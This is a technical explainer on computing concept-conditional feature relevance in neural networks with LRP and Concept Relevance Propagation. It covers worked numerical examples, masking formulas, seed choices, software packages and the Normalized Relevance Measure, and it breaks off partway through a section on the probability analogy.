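# Computing Conditional Feature Relevance in Neural Network Explanations

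## What is feature relevance, and why tie it to a chosen concept?

Feature relevance is a score for how much one feature contributed to a quantity a neural network computed from a given input. If the input is a photograph and the quantity is the network's score for "dog", the feature might be a single pixel or a unit deep inside the network that responds to fur. Researchers use relevance scores to check, for example, whether an image classifier relies on the object in a picture or on a watermark.

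Conditional feature relevance explains a feature inside the network instead of the network's final answer. The researcher picks one feature in a higher layer (nearer the output), called the concept, and scores the features in lower layers (nearer the input) by how much they contributed to it. For example, a unit that responds to dogs' heads probably draws on simpler units for eyes, snouts and fur, and conditional relevance measures how much it depends on each of them in a given image.

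Most of the work described here builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which traces a classifier's decision back to individual pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, and *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extended it to concepts inside the network. The extended method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), first appeared as a preprint in June 2022. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute whose explainable-AI group developed CRP, dates the journal paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* to September 2023.

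### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units, or neurons, that take in numbers from the layer below and pass numbers on to the layer above. The number a unit passes on is its activation. Every connection between two units has a weight, set by training, that multiplies the activation sent along that connection. A unit adds up these weighted activations, usually together with its own constant (the bias), to get its pre-activation. A nonlinear function then turns the pre-activation into the activation. One of the most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces the output scores, one for each possible answer.

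Many image networks contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter is a fixed grid of weights, and the layer records how strongly each position matches it. The responses of one filter form a channel. Since the filter has the same weights everywhere, the units of a channel respond to the same pattern in different places, so Achtibat and colleagues treat a whole channel as a single concept. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because several filters can together encode one concept.

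### How LRP divides up a score

Attribution means dividing an output among the things that produced it. This is easy for a linear model, where the output is a sum of inputs times weights and each input contributes its value times its weight. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study that applied LRP to the way people walk, starts from this case and presents LRP as its generalisation to deep networks. A deep network has no such simple sum, because every layer applies nonlinear functions and each input reaches the output by many routes. LRP handles this by applying the linear reasoning to one layer at a time.

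The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass, which records every activation. The output score then becomes the relevance of the output unit, and a backward pass hands it down. Take a unit $j$ and a unit $i$ in the layer below, with activation $a_i$ and connecting weight $w_{ij}$. The contribution of $i$ to $j$, and the total that $j$ receives, are

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}.$$

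Once $j$ has received relevance $R_j$ from the layer above, LRP passes down to each input the same fraction of $R_j$ as that input supplied of $z_j$. Unit $i$ then adds up what it receives from all the units it feeds:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

Relevance passes through the ReLU itself unchanged. A unit that the ReLU has switched off contributes nothing upward, so it gets nothing back.

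A small network with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. Three lower features have activations 3, 1 and 2, and they feed two hidden units, A and B. A has activation 4, with 3 from feature 1 and 1 from feature 2. B also has activation 4, with 3 from feature 2 and 1 from feature 3. The output unit weights A by 2 and B by 0.5, so A contributes 8 to the output score of 10 and B contributes 2. These contributions are their relevances. In the backward pass, three quarters of A's relevance goes to feature 1 and one quarter to feature 2. Three quarters of B's relevance goes to feature 2 and the rest to feature 3.

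| Lower feature | Activation | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The features' scores add up to 10, the output score. This is no accident of the numbers. Summing over all lower units gives

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j,$$

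because the contributions to each unit sum to $z_j$ and the fraction cancels. The same step works at every layer, so the total at the input equals the score at the output. The name for this property is conservation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits: whatever flows into a neuron flows out again to the neurons below. The review adds a condition, which is that the equality holds exactly only in the absence of bias terms. A bias accounts for part of a unit's pre-activation, and the relevance that corresponds to that part reaches no lower unit.

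Relevance is positive when a feature is evidence for the output that the backward pass started from, and negative when it is evidence against that output. A feature's relevance has the opposite sign from the relevance of the unit it feeds when the feature's contribution and the unit's total have opposite signs.

Conservation alone does not make a set of scores meaningful, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. They divide a linear classifier's output among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores add up correctly, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it, which is unrealistic for most problems. Splitting in proportion to the signed contributions, as above, avoids this. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single formula, and later work has produced many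 variants of the splitting rule, partly because the basic version is undefined when $z_j$ is zero.

### Where, but not what

When LRP is run back to the pixels, it gives each pixel a score, and these scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. A heatmap shows clearly where the evidence was, but much less clearly what the network detected there.

In the small network above, feature 2 gets 2 through A and 1.5 through B, but its total score of 3.5 doesn't show this split. If A and B respond to different things, the total mixes them. The contributions can also partly cancel. Suppose the output unit weighted B by −0.5, so that B lowered the output score. The output score would be 6, and feature 2 would get 2 through A and −1.5 through B. Its total of 0.5 would look close to irrelevant, although it supplies a quarter of A and three quarters of B.

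Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the same thing with birds. Their classifier labels one photograph as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, and the heatmap lights up on the head, above all on the black eye and a red stripe. Was it the colour of the stripe that mattered, or its shape? How much did the eye count next to the plumage? The heatmap cannot settle either point. Nor does it help much to compare species, since across their examples the heatmaps almost always point to the head or upper body, whichever bird the network is classifying. When they separated the relevance by channel, the most relevant feature for this prediction turned out to be a dotted texture, located mainly on the bird's torso. (The names of the channels are their own reading of example images.)

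A heatmap can mislead viewers about which concept matters most, partly because concepts cover areas of different sizes. In a picture of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that the "fur" concept contributed more to the prediction than the "eye" concept. But fur covers a large part of the image, so its relevance is spread thinly over many pixels, while the eye's smaller total falls on a few pixels and shows up as bright red. Viewers who read brightness as importance will wrongly rank the eye above the fur.

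Heatmaps avoid this mixing in one place, the output layer. An explanation of the score for "dog" starts the backward pass from that score only and sets the others to zero. Achtibat and colleagues show with handwritten digits that if relevance flows back from all ten digit scores at once, the map marks relevant pixels without indicating which digit they support. CRP makes the same selection in the hidden layers, letting relevance through only at chosen units. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial on LRP and related techniques, had already described how to filter the backward flow to what passes through a single neuron or channel, and so recover parts of an explanation that the heatmap would otherwise mix together.

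### Why activation is no substitute

Finding the most active units on an image takes less computation than calculating relevance, but those units may not represent the concepts that matter to the network's output. A unit's activation depends only on the layers below it, not on whether the layers above use it.

Consider a ReLU unit with two inputs, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. If the inputs have activations 5 and 6, the pre-activation is −1 and the ReLU outputs zero, so neither input has any effect through this unit, even though both are strongly active. If the activations are 2 and 0.5, the unit outputs 1.5 and both inputs get relevance. Achtibat and colleagues use a case of this kind to explain why the images that activate a unit most strongly may be poor examples of how the network uses it. For the neurons of one channel in an intermediate layer of a ResNet, a widely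 used image network, they found a correlation of only 0.111 between average activation and average relevance. For a single strongly activating neuron, compared across images, the correlation was 0.547. Activation carries some information about relevance, because $a_i$ appears in the formula, but it is an unreliable guide to the ranking. We can't tell from two correlations in one layer how unreliable it is in general.

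In another example, four channels all respond to buttons, and all four are active on a photograph of a remote control. Two of them, which respond to round buttons, have positive relevance for "remote control". A third, which responds to the layout of a computer keyboard, has negative relevance, and the fourth has none. On a photograph of a laptop, the pattern nearly reverses, with positive relevance for the keyboard channel and negative relevance for the round-button channels. The activation maps look partly alike in both cases, which would suggest that the four channels are redundant detectors.

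Interventions on language models support the same conclusion. In ablation, researchers set a component's activation to zero, or to another fixed value, and observe how the output changes. Zero is the simplest choice but not a neutral one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state, and that a popular alternative is the component's mean activation over a reference set of inputs.

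In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ablated features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. They tested Google's Gemma 2 9B on reading-comprehension questions that it answered correctly without ablation. They ranked the features by mean activation and, separately, by activation multiplied by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. Zeroing the top ten features by activation left 91.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 51.2% for the top ten by gradient times activation. Their score is not LRP, so the result does not validate LRP's rankings, but it shows how much a ranking can miss when it leaves out how the feature affects the output.

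Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example of this gap in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a related Gemma model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked features by a statistical measure of how their activations vary with the model's behaviour. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, which means that feature had been lowering the probability. They chose the example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

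### Two questions

Once relevance can flow through a chosen unit alone, we can ask separately how relevant the unit's concept is to the output and which lower-layer features are relevant to that concept. A heatmap combines the answers to these two questions.

The answers can differ sharply. In the small network, hidden unit B accounts for 2 of the 10 points of output score, so it matters fairly little to the prediction. Three quarters of B's relevance goes to feature 2, one quarter to feature 3, and none to feature 1, even though feature 1 has the highest score of the three for the output as a whole.

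Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, make the distinction precise. They scale the total relevance in the network to one and treat it as a quantity that flows along routes from input to output. A neuron's relevance to the output is the sum of the relevance on every route that passes through it. Its relevance given a higher neuron, called the relevance share, is the proportion of the relevance passing through the higher neuron that also passes through the lower one. Feature 2 has a relevance of 0.35 to the output and a relevance share of 0.75 in B.

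In a real network, the concept and the lower features are usually all channels. Achtibat and colleagues used a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, and picked a channel they had labelled "animal on branch". The relevance that reached this channel went on to lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

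## How is the conditional relevance of a lower-layer feature calculated?

CRP traced "animal on branch" back to channels for wood and feathers by making one change to the LRP backward pass. At the layer that contains the concept, CRP keeps the concept's relevance and sets the relevance of every other unit to zero, so any relevance that lower-layer features then receive has come through the concept.

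The forward pass is the same as in LRP. The backward pass starts from a seed value, usually the score of one output, such as "bee-eater". LRP propagates this value down layer by layer to the concept's layer, where a mask keeps the concept's relevance and sets all other relevance to zero. Below that layer, LRP distributes the remaining relevance as usual. The relevance that a lower-layer unit receives is its conditional relevance.

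CRP applies the mask after the forward pass, so the mask changes relevance but not activations or the output score. Ablation, by contrast, changes what the higher layers compute.

### The masked formula

In LRP, a unit $j$ passes the amount $\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$ to a unit $i$ in the layer below. Achtibat and colleagues call this amount a message, and they add a factor that either lets it through or blocks it:

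$$R^{(l-1,l)}_{i\leftarrow j}(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta\cup\theta_l)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\sum_{c\in\theta_l}\delta_{jc}\cdot R^{l}_{j}(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, unit $j$ is in layer $l$, and unit $i$ is one layer lower. The condition set $\theta$ holds the selections that the backward pass has already reached, and $\theta_l$ holds the units that the researcher has selected in layer $l$. The Kronecker delta $\delta_{jc}$ is one when $j$ and $c$ are the same unit and zero otherwise, so the sum is one if $j$ is in $\theta_l$ and zero if it isn't.

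By convention, CRP treats a layer without conditions as if its list named every unit, because an empty list, taken literally, would block all relevance.

Unit $i$ adds up its incoming messages as before. If the researcher has selected a single unit $c$, only one message is left:

$$R_i=\frac{z_{ic}}{z_c}\,R_c.$$

Relevance is still conserved after masking, so the scores of the units in any lower layer add up to $R_c$, the concept's own relevance. Achtibat and colleagues measure how much a concept contributed to a prediction by adding up the conditional relevance in any layer below the mask, including the pixels. The sum can also be used to check an implementation, although biases and some propagation rules will make it differ from $R_c$.

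The same notation covers the choice of an output. To explain class $y$, the backward pass starts with

$$R^{L}_{j}(\mathbf{x}\mid y)=\delta_{jy}\,f_j(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $L$ is the output layer and $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the score of output $j$.

### A worked example

Take a small network with three lower features, A, B and C, whose activations are 2, 1 and 4. They feed two units in the next layer, P and Q, which will serve as the concepts. P weights the three features by 2, 1 and −0.25, and Q weights them by 0.5, 1 and 1. There are no biases, so the pre-activations are

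$$z_P = 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 + 4\cdot(-0.25) = 4, \qquad z_Q = 2\cdot 0.5 + 1\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 1 = 6.$$

P and Q are both positive, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is 3P + Q = 18. P contributes 12 and Q contributes 6, and these amounts are their relevances.

To condition on P, CRP multiplies P's relevance by one and Q's by zero, so none of Q's 6 points pass to the lower layer. CRP divides P's 12 points among A, B and C in proportion to their contributions to P, which were 4, 1 and −1, for a total of 4. A gets 12, B gets 3 and C gets −3. C's score is negative because C lowered P, and P counts in favour of the output.

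To condition on Q, the mask keeps Q's 6 points and drops P's 12. The contributions to Q were 1, 1 and 4 out of 6, so A gets 1, B gets 1 and C gets 4.

| Lower feature | Activation | Contribution to P | Contribution to Q | Relevance through P | Relevance through Q | Unconditional relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
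| Sum | | 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

The features rank A, B, C both for the output as a whole and for P. For Q, C ranks first, and A and B tie for second. C supplies two thirds of Q and ranks last overall only because its effects through P (−3) and Q (4) nearly cancel.

An ordinary backward pass also computes both of C's messages, but LRP software normally adds them and stores only the total. The mask keeps them separate by letting through only one concept's messages at a time.

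### Combining conditions

A condition set can include several units, in the same layer or in different layers. Achtibat and colleagues compare several conditions in the same layer to a logical OR and conditions in different layers to a logical AND.

Suppose that layer $l$ of an image classifier has channels for fur and for eyes. The set $\{L:\{\text{dog}\},\; l:\{\text{fur}\}\}$ has conditions in two layers, so it selects only the relevance that starts from "dog" and also passes through the fur channel. If we add the eye channel to the second list, relevance may pass through either fur or eyes.

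The comparison with logic is loose, because CRP adds up the relevance that takes the permitted routes rather than testing whether an image contains fur or eyes. The score under an OR condition is the sum of the scores under its parts. In the worked example, selecting P and Q together gives A, B and C scores of 13, 4 and 1, the same as without a condition, and C's two effects cancel again. An OR condition therefore makes most sense for units that work together. If one unit supports the output and another opposes it, the combined score can hide both effects. Achtibat and colleagues computed a combined heatmap for the four button channels in their remote-control and laptop photographs, as well as a separate one for each channel.

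Conditions in two hidden layers answer a more detailed question. Suppose that the worked example has a further layer below A, B and C, with features D and E. A gets all of its activation from E, and B gets all of its activation from D. C gets three quarters from D and one quarter from E. After the mask at Q, the relevances of A, B and C are 1, 1 and 4. One more step down gives

$$R_D = 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 4 = 4, \qquad R_E = 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 = 2.$$

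D scores higher than E for Q when every route is counted. To find how much of D's 4 points went through C, we need another backward pass with a second mask that keeps only C. This pass gives D a score of 3 and E a score of 1.

One backward pass is generally enough to score all the units in all the lower layers for one concept, but it doesn't separate the intermediate units through which those lower units contributed. To graph how a concept is built up, Achtibat and colleagues first rank the channels one layer down. They then run another backward pass for each of the top $k$ channels, keeping the mask on the original concept and adding one on the lower channel. They repeat this at each further layer. The number of passes can grow quickly, since keeping three channels at every step means three extra passes for the first step and up to nine for the next.

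### One score for each channel

So far each feature has been a single unit. In a convolutional layer, a researcher usually wants one score for a whole channel.

Achtibat and colleagues label each unit by its position and its channel. Let $(p,q)$ be a position in the concept's channel $k$, and let $(u,v)$ be a position in a lower channel $i$. The mask applies to the channel label only. It keeps channel $k$ at every position and removes all the other channels. The message from one unit to another is then

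$$R^{(l-1,l)}_{(u,v,i)\leftarrow(p,q,k)}(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta_c)=\frac{z_{(u,v,i)(p,q,k)}}{z_{(p,q,k)}}\,R^{l}_{(p,q,k)}(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta_c),$$

where $\theta_c$ is the condition set that selects the concept. This is the same split as before with longer labels. A filter covers only a small patch of the layer below, so most pairs of units have no connection and their messages are zero. To score lower channel $i$, CRP adds up all the messages that its units receive:

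$$R^{l-1}_{i}(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta_c)=\sum_{u,v}\,\sum_{p,q} R^{(l-1,l)}_{(u,v,i)\leftarrow(p,q,k)}(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta_c).$$

Summing over positions preserves conservation, so the scores of all the lower channels add up to the relevance of the concept's channel. Taking each channel's largest value would not preserve it. The sum does favour features that cover a lot of the image, since many small amounts can outweigh one large one. A channel that supports the concept in one place and opposes it in another can also get a low score because its effects cancel, as C's did above. To reduce this problem, a researcher can sum only over the positions $(p,q)$ or $(u,v)$ inside a chosen region, such as a bird's beak, and score the channels for that region alone.

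The last step is to sort the channels from the highest score to the lowest:

$$\mathcal{B}=\{b_1,\dots,b_n\}=\operatorname{argsort}^{\text{desc}}_{i}\;R^{l-1}_{i}(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta_c).$$

The argsort function returns the channels' indices in order of their scores. The first $k$ entries are the channels that support the concept most in this input, and the last entries support it least or count against it. The next part describes an exception, when the concept itself has negative relevance. Sorting by absolute value instead puts the channels with the strongest effect in either direction first. For P in the worked example, A, B and C have scores of 12, 3 and −3, so they rank in that order by signed score, but B and C tie by absolute value.

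The procedure is the same for data that isn't laid out in two dimensions. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a network that takes 512-letter stretches of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible the DNA is in each of 12 types of embryonic cell. The network's filters slide along the sequence, so a channel's score is the sum of its relevance over one row of positions. A fully connected layer has no positions to sum over, so each neuron has its own score.

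### What the backward pass starts from

The backward pass can start at the output or at a channel. To find where a channel's concept contributes to a particular class, Achtibat and colleagues start from the class score and condition on the channel. To find what in the input activated the channel, regardless of class, they start at the channel itself and use its activations as the seed, so nothing above the channel enters the calculation.

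For a single neuron, the two seeds give nearly the same information. Each lower-layer feature's score is a fraction of the neuron's relevance $R_c$, and the forward pass determines those fractions. Changing the seed changes only $R_c$, so it scales every score by the same factor. This also holds several layers down, because each step of LRP multiplies relevances by fixed fractions and adds them.

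In the worked example, P has a relevance of 12 and an activation of 4. Through P, A, B and C get scores of 12, 3 and −3 when the output is the seed, and 4, 1 and −1 when P's activation is the seed. The second set of scores is a third of the size, but the ranking is the same. For Q, both seeds give the same scores because its relevance and activation are both 6.

The ranking does change if the neuron's relevance is negative. Suppose the output were 3P − Q. Its score would be 6, Q's relevance would be −6, and A, B and C would get −1, −1 and −4 through Q. C would now come last, although it still contributes the most to Q, because its strong support for Q makes it the strongest evidence against the output along this route. A researcher who used this ranking to learn what Q consists of would get the order backwards. If the output did not depend on Q at all, every score seeded from the output would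 be zero, and the features could not be ranked. Seeding with Q's own activation would still give 1, 1 and 4.

With a whole channel, the difference can go beyond a reversal, because a channel has a separate activation and a separate relevance at each position. Let $s_{ip}$ be the fraction of the total at position $p$ that comes from lower channel $i$. The channel's score is

$$R_i=\sum_p s_{ip}\,R_p.$$

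If the seed is the channel's own activation, $R_p$ is the activation at position $p$. If the seed is the output, $R_p$ depends on how the higher layers used that position. The two seeds weight the positions differently, and different lower channels may be important at each position.

In an example with two positions, the concept's channel has activation 4 at position 1, with 3 from lower channel F and 1 from lower channel G. At position 2, it has activation 8, with 2 from F and 6 from G. The weight for the output is 3 at position 1 and 0.5 at position 2, so the relevances are 4 × 3 = 12 and 8 × 0.5 = 4.

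| Seed | Relevance at position 1 | Relevance at position 2 | Score of F | Score of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channel's own activation | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| The output score | 12 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

G ranks first when the activation is the seed, because the channel responded most strongly at position 2, where G dominated. Using the output as the seed puts F first, because the output depended mostly on position 1. The rankings could differ in the same way for a photograph if a channel for round shapes responds to both a wheel and the sun, but the classifier uses only the wheel.

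Relevance at the two positions can have opposite signs. If the output weighted them by 1 and −0.5, their relevances would be 4 and −4. The channel's total relevance would be zero, but F would score 2 and G would score −2. The conditional scores below a channel can therefore be large even when its total relevance is near zero.

The two seeds must produce the same ranking or its reverse whenever relevance is the same multiple of activation at every position. In the DNA network, this is true only of the last convolutional layer. Its output is averaged over all positions and then passed through a single linear layer, so every position of a channel has the same weight in the network's output. In the four lower convolutional layers, the same pattern can affect the output differently at different positions, so the rankings can differ.

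The DNA study's main analysis, which looks for the short DNA patterns that each channel detects, starts from the prediction for a cell type. The study starts from the channel's own activation when the goal is a map of what the channel detects in general. The choice of seed for rankings should also depend on the question. The activation is the more direct seed for finding out what a concept consists of in a given input, while the output is the right seed for finding out which lower features mattered to a prediction through the concept. Published rankings are hard to interpret unless they state which seed they used.

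Some networks have no single output score to start from. An image-segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class, and an object detector draws many boxes and scores the classes in each. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) adapted CRP to both in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. For segmentation, they set the seed to one at every pixel where the chosen class has the highest score and to zero everywhere else, so each of these pixels counts equally regardless of the network's confidence. They can also limit the seed to a region to explain, for example, only the wheels of a bus. For object detection, the seed is the class score of one box, so each detected object gets its own explanation.

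The size of the seed matters when researchers compare inputs. Achtibat and colleagues recommend starting from the unmodified output score, which makes every relevance proportional to it. This has no effect on the ranking within one image, but between images, a channel can get a larger score simply because the network was more confident. It became a problem when they fed general photographs into a network that had learned only birds. The outputs were low, so relevance rankings of images rarely put the photographs near the top. Their remedy is to divide each relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer:

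$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R}{\sum_k |R_k|}.$$

Scores then lie between −1 and 1, whatever the output. The researchers warn that this removes a useful filter, because low confidence is often a sign that the network isn't really using its features on that image.

### Running the calculation

The following pseudocode covers the usual case, with the output score as the seed.

```
run the network on the input and store all activations
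R = 0 for every output
R[chosen output] = score of the chosen output      # the seed

layer = output layer
while layer is above lower_layer:
    if layer is concept_layer:
        set R to 0 in every channel except the concept
    R = split R among the units one layer down
    layer = next layer down

score[i] = sum of R over all positions of channel i
return the channels sorted by score, highest first
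```

When the concept's own activation is the seed, the loop starts at the concept's layer, with $R$ equal to the concept's activations and zero in all other channels. This version skips the layers above the concept and needs no mask.

Each condition set requires one backward pass. That pass scores every lower channel, so the amount of computation depends much more on the number of concepts than on the number of features to be ranked. In the DNA study, each sequence needed a separate calculation for each of the 12 cell types, even before any conditioning on individual channels.

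The passes are independent, so software can process many in one batch, with a copy of the input and a different mask for each concept. Achtibat and colleagues timed this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. Computing heatmaps for all 512 channels of one late layer took 11.6 seconds on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, in batches of 16, and 8 seconds on a Titan RTX, in batches of 32. Explaining one image through its few most relevant channels took less than a second. They had not fully optimised their code, and newer graphics cards are faster. According to Dreyer and colleagues, methods that cover parts of the input and rerun the network each time can take minutes for one image.

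The developers of CRP distribute it as a Python package, zennit-crp. The short example on its Python Package Index page, *zennit crp*, uses the condition set `{'features.27': [50], 'y': [1]}`, which selects channel 50 in the layer features.27 and output number 1. The package returns the relevances for each layer the user chooses to record. A second function adds them up by channel, and a standard sorting command ranks the channels.

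To rank features by their contribution to channel 50 of features.27, the user has to read relevance at a layer below features.27, such as features.24. The example sets its condition at features.27 but ranks the channels of features.40, which is nearer the output. Relevance passes through features.40 before it reaches the mask at features.27, so the ranking is for the output class rather than channel 50, as a comment in the code indicates.

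The package builds on Zennit, a more general library for LRP and similar methods. Zennit replaces the gradients that PyTorch, a deep-learning library, normally computes in a backward pass. According to Zennit's *Getting started* guide, this works only if every part of the model is a PyTorch module, including the activation functions. A model that calls its ReLU as a plain function may therefore need rewriting before Zennit can explain it, even if the model runs correctly.

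Batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations, also needs special handling. Achtibat and colleagues merge these layers into neighbouring ones before running CRP. The merged network computes the same outputs but has different relevance scores, because LRP follows the individual steps of a calculation and merging changes those steps. The DNA study's researchers left batch normalisation out of their network because they found that it distorted their scores. They also avoided max-pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, because it interferes with conservation. Their study, dated October 2026, used Zennit 0.4.6 with zennit-crp 0.6.0, the same releases that Achtibat and colleagues list for their experiments.

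Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation* tutorial describes another version, written for the Julia programming language, in which the user chooses a layer and then either lists channels or asks for the $n$ most relevant ones. The results for several concepts come back as one batch, sorted first by concept and then by input. With two images and three concepts, for instance, the first two results are both images explained through the first concept.

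CRP's developers maintain a separate package, LXT, for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. LXT extends LRP to attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and produces a relevance score for every neuron as a by-product of the backward pass. These scores are unconditional, and restricting them to one concept requires a mask like CRP's. LXT's documentation describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific purposes, so companies should check the licence before using the package.

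## What exactly does a conditional score measure?

In the worked example, C received a score of 4 through Q. That is two thirds of Q's relevance, two ninths of the output score, and four times C's own total of 1. These ratios measure different things, and the label "conditional" does not specify which is meant. Xiong and colleagues distinguish them in the Normalized Relevance Measure (NRM), the framework that the relevance share comes from. Researchers usually specify an LRP method as a procedure, stating where to start, which units to mask, and where to stop. In NRM, Xiong and colleagues define the quantity first and derive the procedure from it.

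### The relevance of a walk

NRM builds every score out of walks. A walk is a route through the network that takes one unit per layer, such as output–Q–C–D in the extended version of the worked example. Its relevance is the output's relevance multiplied by the share that passes down at each step:

$$R(n^{(0)},\dots,n^{(L)})=R(n^{(L)})\prod_{l=1}^{L}R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)}).$$

Here $n^{(l)}$ is the walk's unit in layer $l$. The factor $R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)})$, the one-step share, is the lower unit's contribution to the upper unit divided by the sum of all contributions to that upper unit. Under the basic LRP rule and without biases, it equals $z_{ij}/z_j$.

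NRM scales the output scores to sum to one, so the single output of the worked example has a relevance of 1. Q supplied a third of the output, C supplied two thirds of Q, and D supplied three quarters of C. The walk through all of them has a relevance of

$$1\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}=\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

With masks at both Q and C, D received a score of 3, which is one sixth of the original output score of 18.

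Multiplying the shares assumes that a unit splits its relevance in the same proportions wherever that relevance came from. LRP meets this assumption because the forward pass alone determines the proportions. Skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, would break it. Xiong and colleagues solve this by adding copies of the skipped units to the layers in between, which pass their values on unchanged. These copies are only notional and don't change what the network computes.

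Walk scores then behave like weights or volumes, except that they can be negative. An empty set of walks has a relevance of zero, all the walks together have a relevance of one, and the scores of groups that share no walks add up. This makes relevance a signed measure.

The definition requires the contributions to each unit to have a positive sum, so that the shares can be scaled to add up to one. An inactive ReLU unit may not meet this condition, but it has no relevance to divide. Biases absorb some relevance in plain LRP, but NRM divides all of it among the real inputs.

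### Joint, marginal and conditional relevance

All the other scores come from adding up walks and dividing the sums. The joint relevance of two units in different layers is the total for all walks that pass through both. The marginal relevance of one unit is the total for all walks through that unit, which is its unconditional relevance on the new scale. Conditional relevance is the ratio of the two:

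$$R(i\mid c)=\frac{R(i,c)}{R(c)}.$$

For the worked example, dividing every score by 18 gives the following table.

| Lower feature | Jointly with P | Jointly with Q | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/18 | 13/18 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/18 | 2/9 |
| C | −1/6 | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| Sum | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

C and Q have a joint relevance of 2/9, and Q alone has 1/3. Dividing the joint relevance by Q's relevance gives C's share of Q, which is 2/3.

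For neighbouring layers and the basic rule, this share has a concrete meaning. C supplied 4 of the 6 units of Q's pre-activation, and if A and B stayed as they were, removing C would lower Q by exactly two thirds. Over several layers the guarantee disappears, because removing a feature can switch ReLUs on or off along the way, while the shares describe the network only as it was on the original input. (In the removal tests that Xiong and colleagues ran on handwritten digits and photographs, joint relevance still did better than the alternatives they tried.)

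In NRM's terms, a CRP score is a joint relevance of the lower feature, the concept and the output. Achtibat and colleagues call these scores concept-conditional and write them as $R(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta)$, with a vertical bar like the one in a conditional probability. But CRP never divides by the concept's relevance, so the scores below Q do not add up to one. Only the relevance share is conditional in the sense used in probability theory.

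Xiong and colleagues use the same vocabulary to state what several existing methods compute:

| Method | Quantity it computes |
|---|---|
| LRP | Joint relevance of an input feature and the chosen output |
| Concept relevance (the score CRP gives a hidden unit for a prediction) | Joint relevance of the hidden unit and the output |
| CRP | Joint relevance of an input feature, a hidden unit and the output |
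| Subgraph LRP (a method for graph networks) | Relevance of all walks that stay inside a chosen set of units over several layers, given the output |

LRP gives a joint score when the backward pass starts with the output's own relevance as its seed, and a score conditional on that output when the seed is one. A seed of one also gives conditional scores when the pass starts at a concept. For example, starting at Q directly gives A, B and C their shares of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

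For one concept with positive relevance, joint relevance and share rank the lower features identically because they differ by a constant factor. They can disagree across concepts. In the first small network, feature 2 is linked more strongly to hidden unit A by joint relevance (2 points against 1.5), but more strongly to hidden unit B by share (three quarters against one quarter). A researcher needs the joint score to find which route carried more of feature 2's effect on the prediction, and the share to find which hidden unit depends more on feature 2.

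For a whole channel, dividing by the concept's relevance does not remove the influence of the seed. In the earlier two-position example, F's share of the channel is 10/16, or about 63%, when the seed is the output, and 5/12, or about 42%, when the seed is the channel's own activation.

### Where the analogy with probability breaks

We can also turn the ratio around and ask how much of C's relevance passes through Q:

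$$R(Q\mid C)=\frac{2/9}{1/18}=4,\qquad R(P\mid C)=\frac{-1/6}{1/18}=-3.$$

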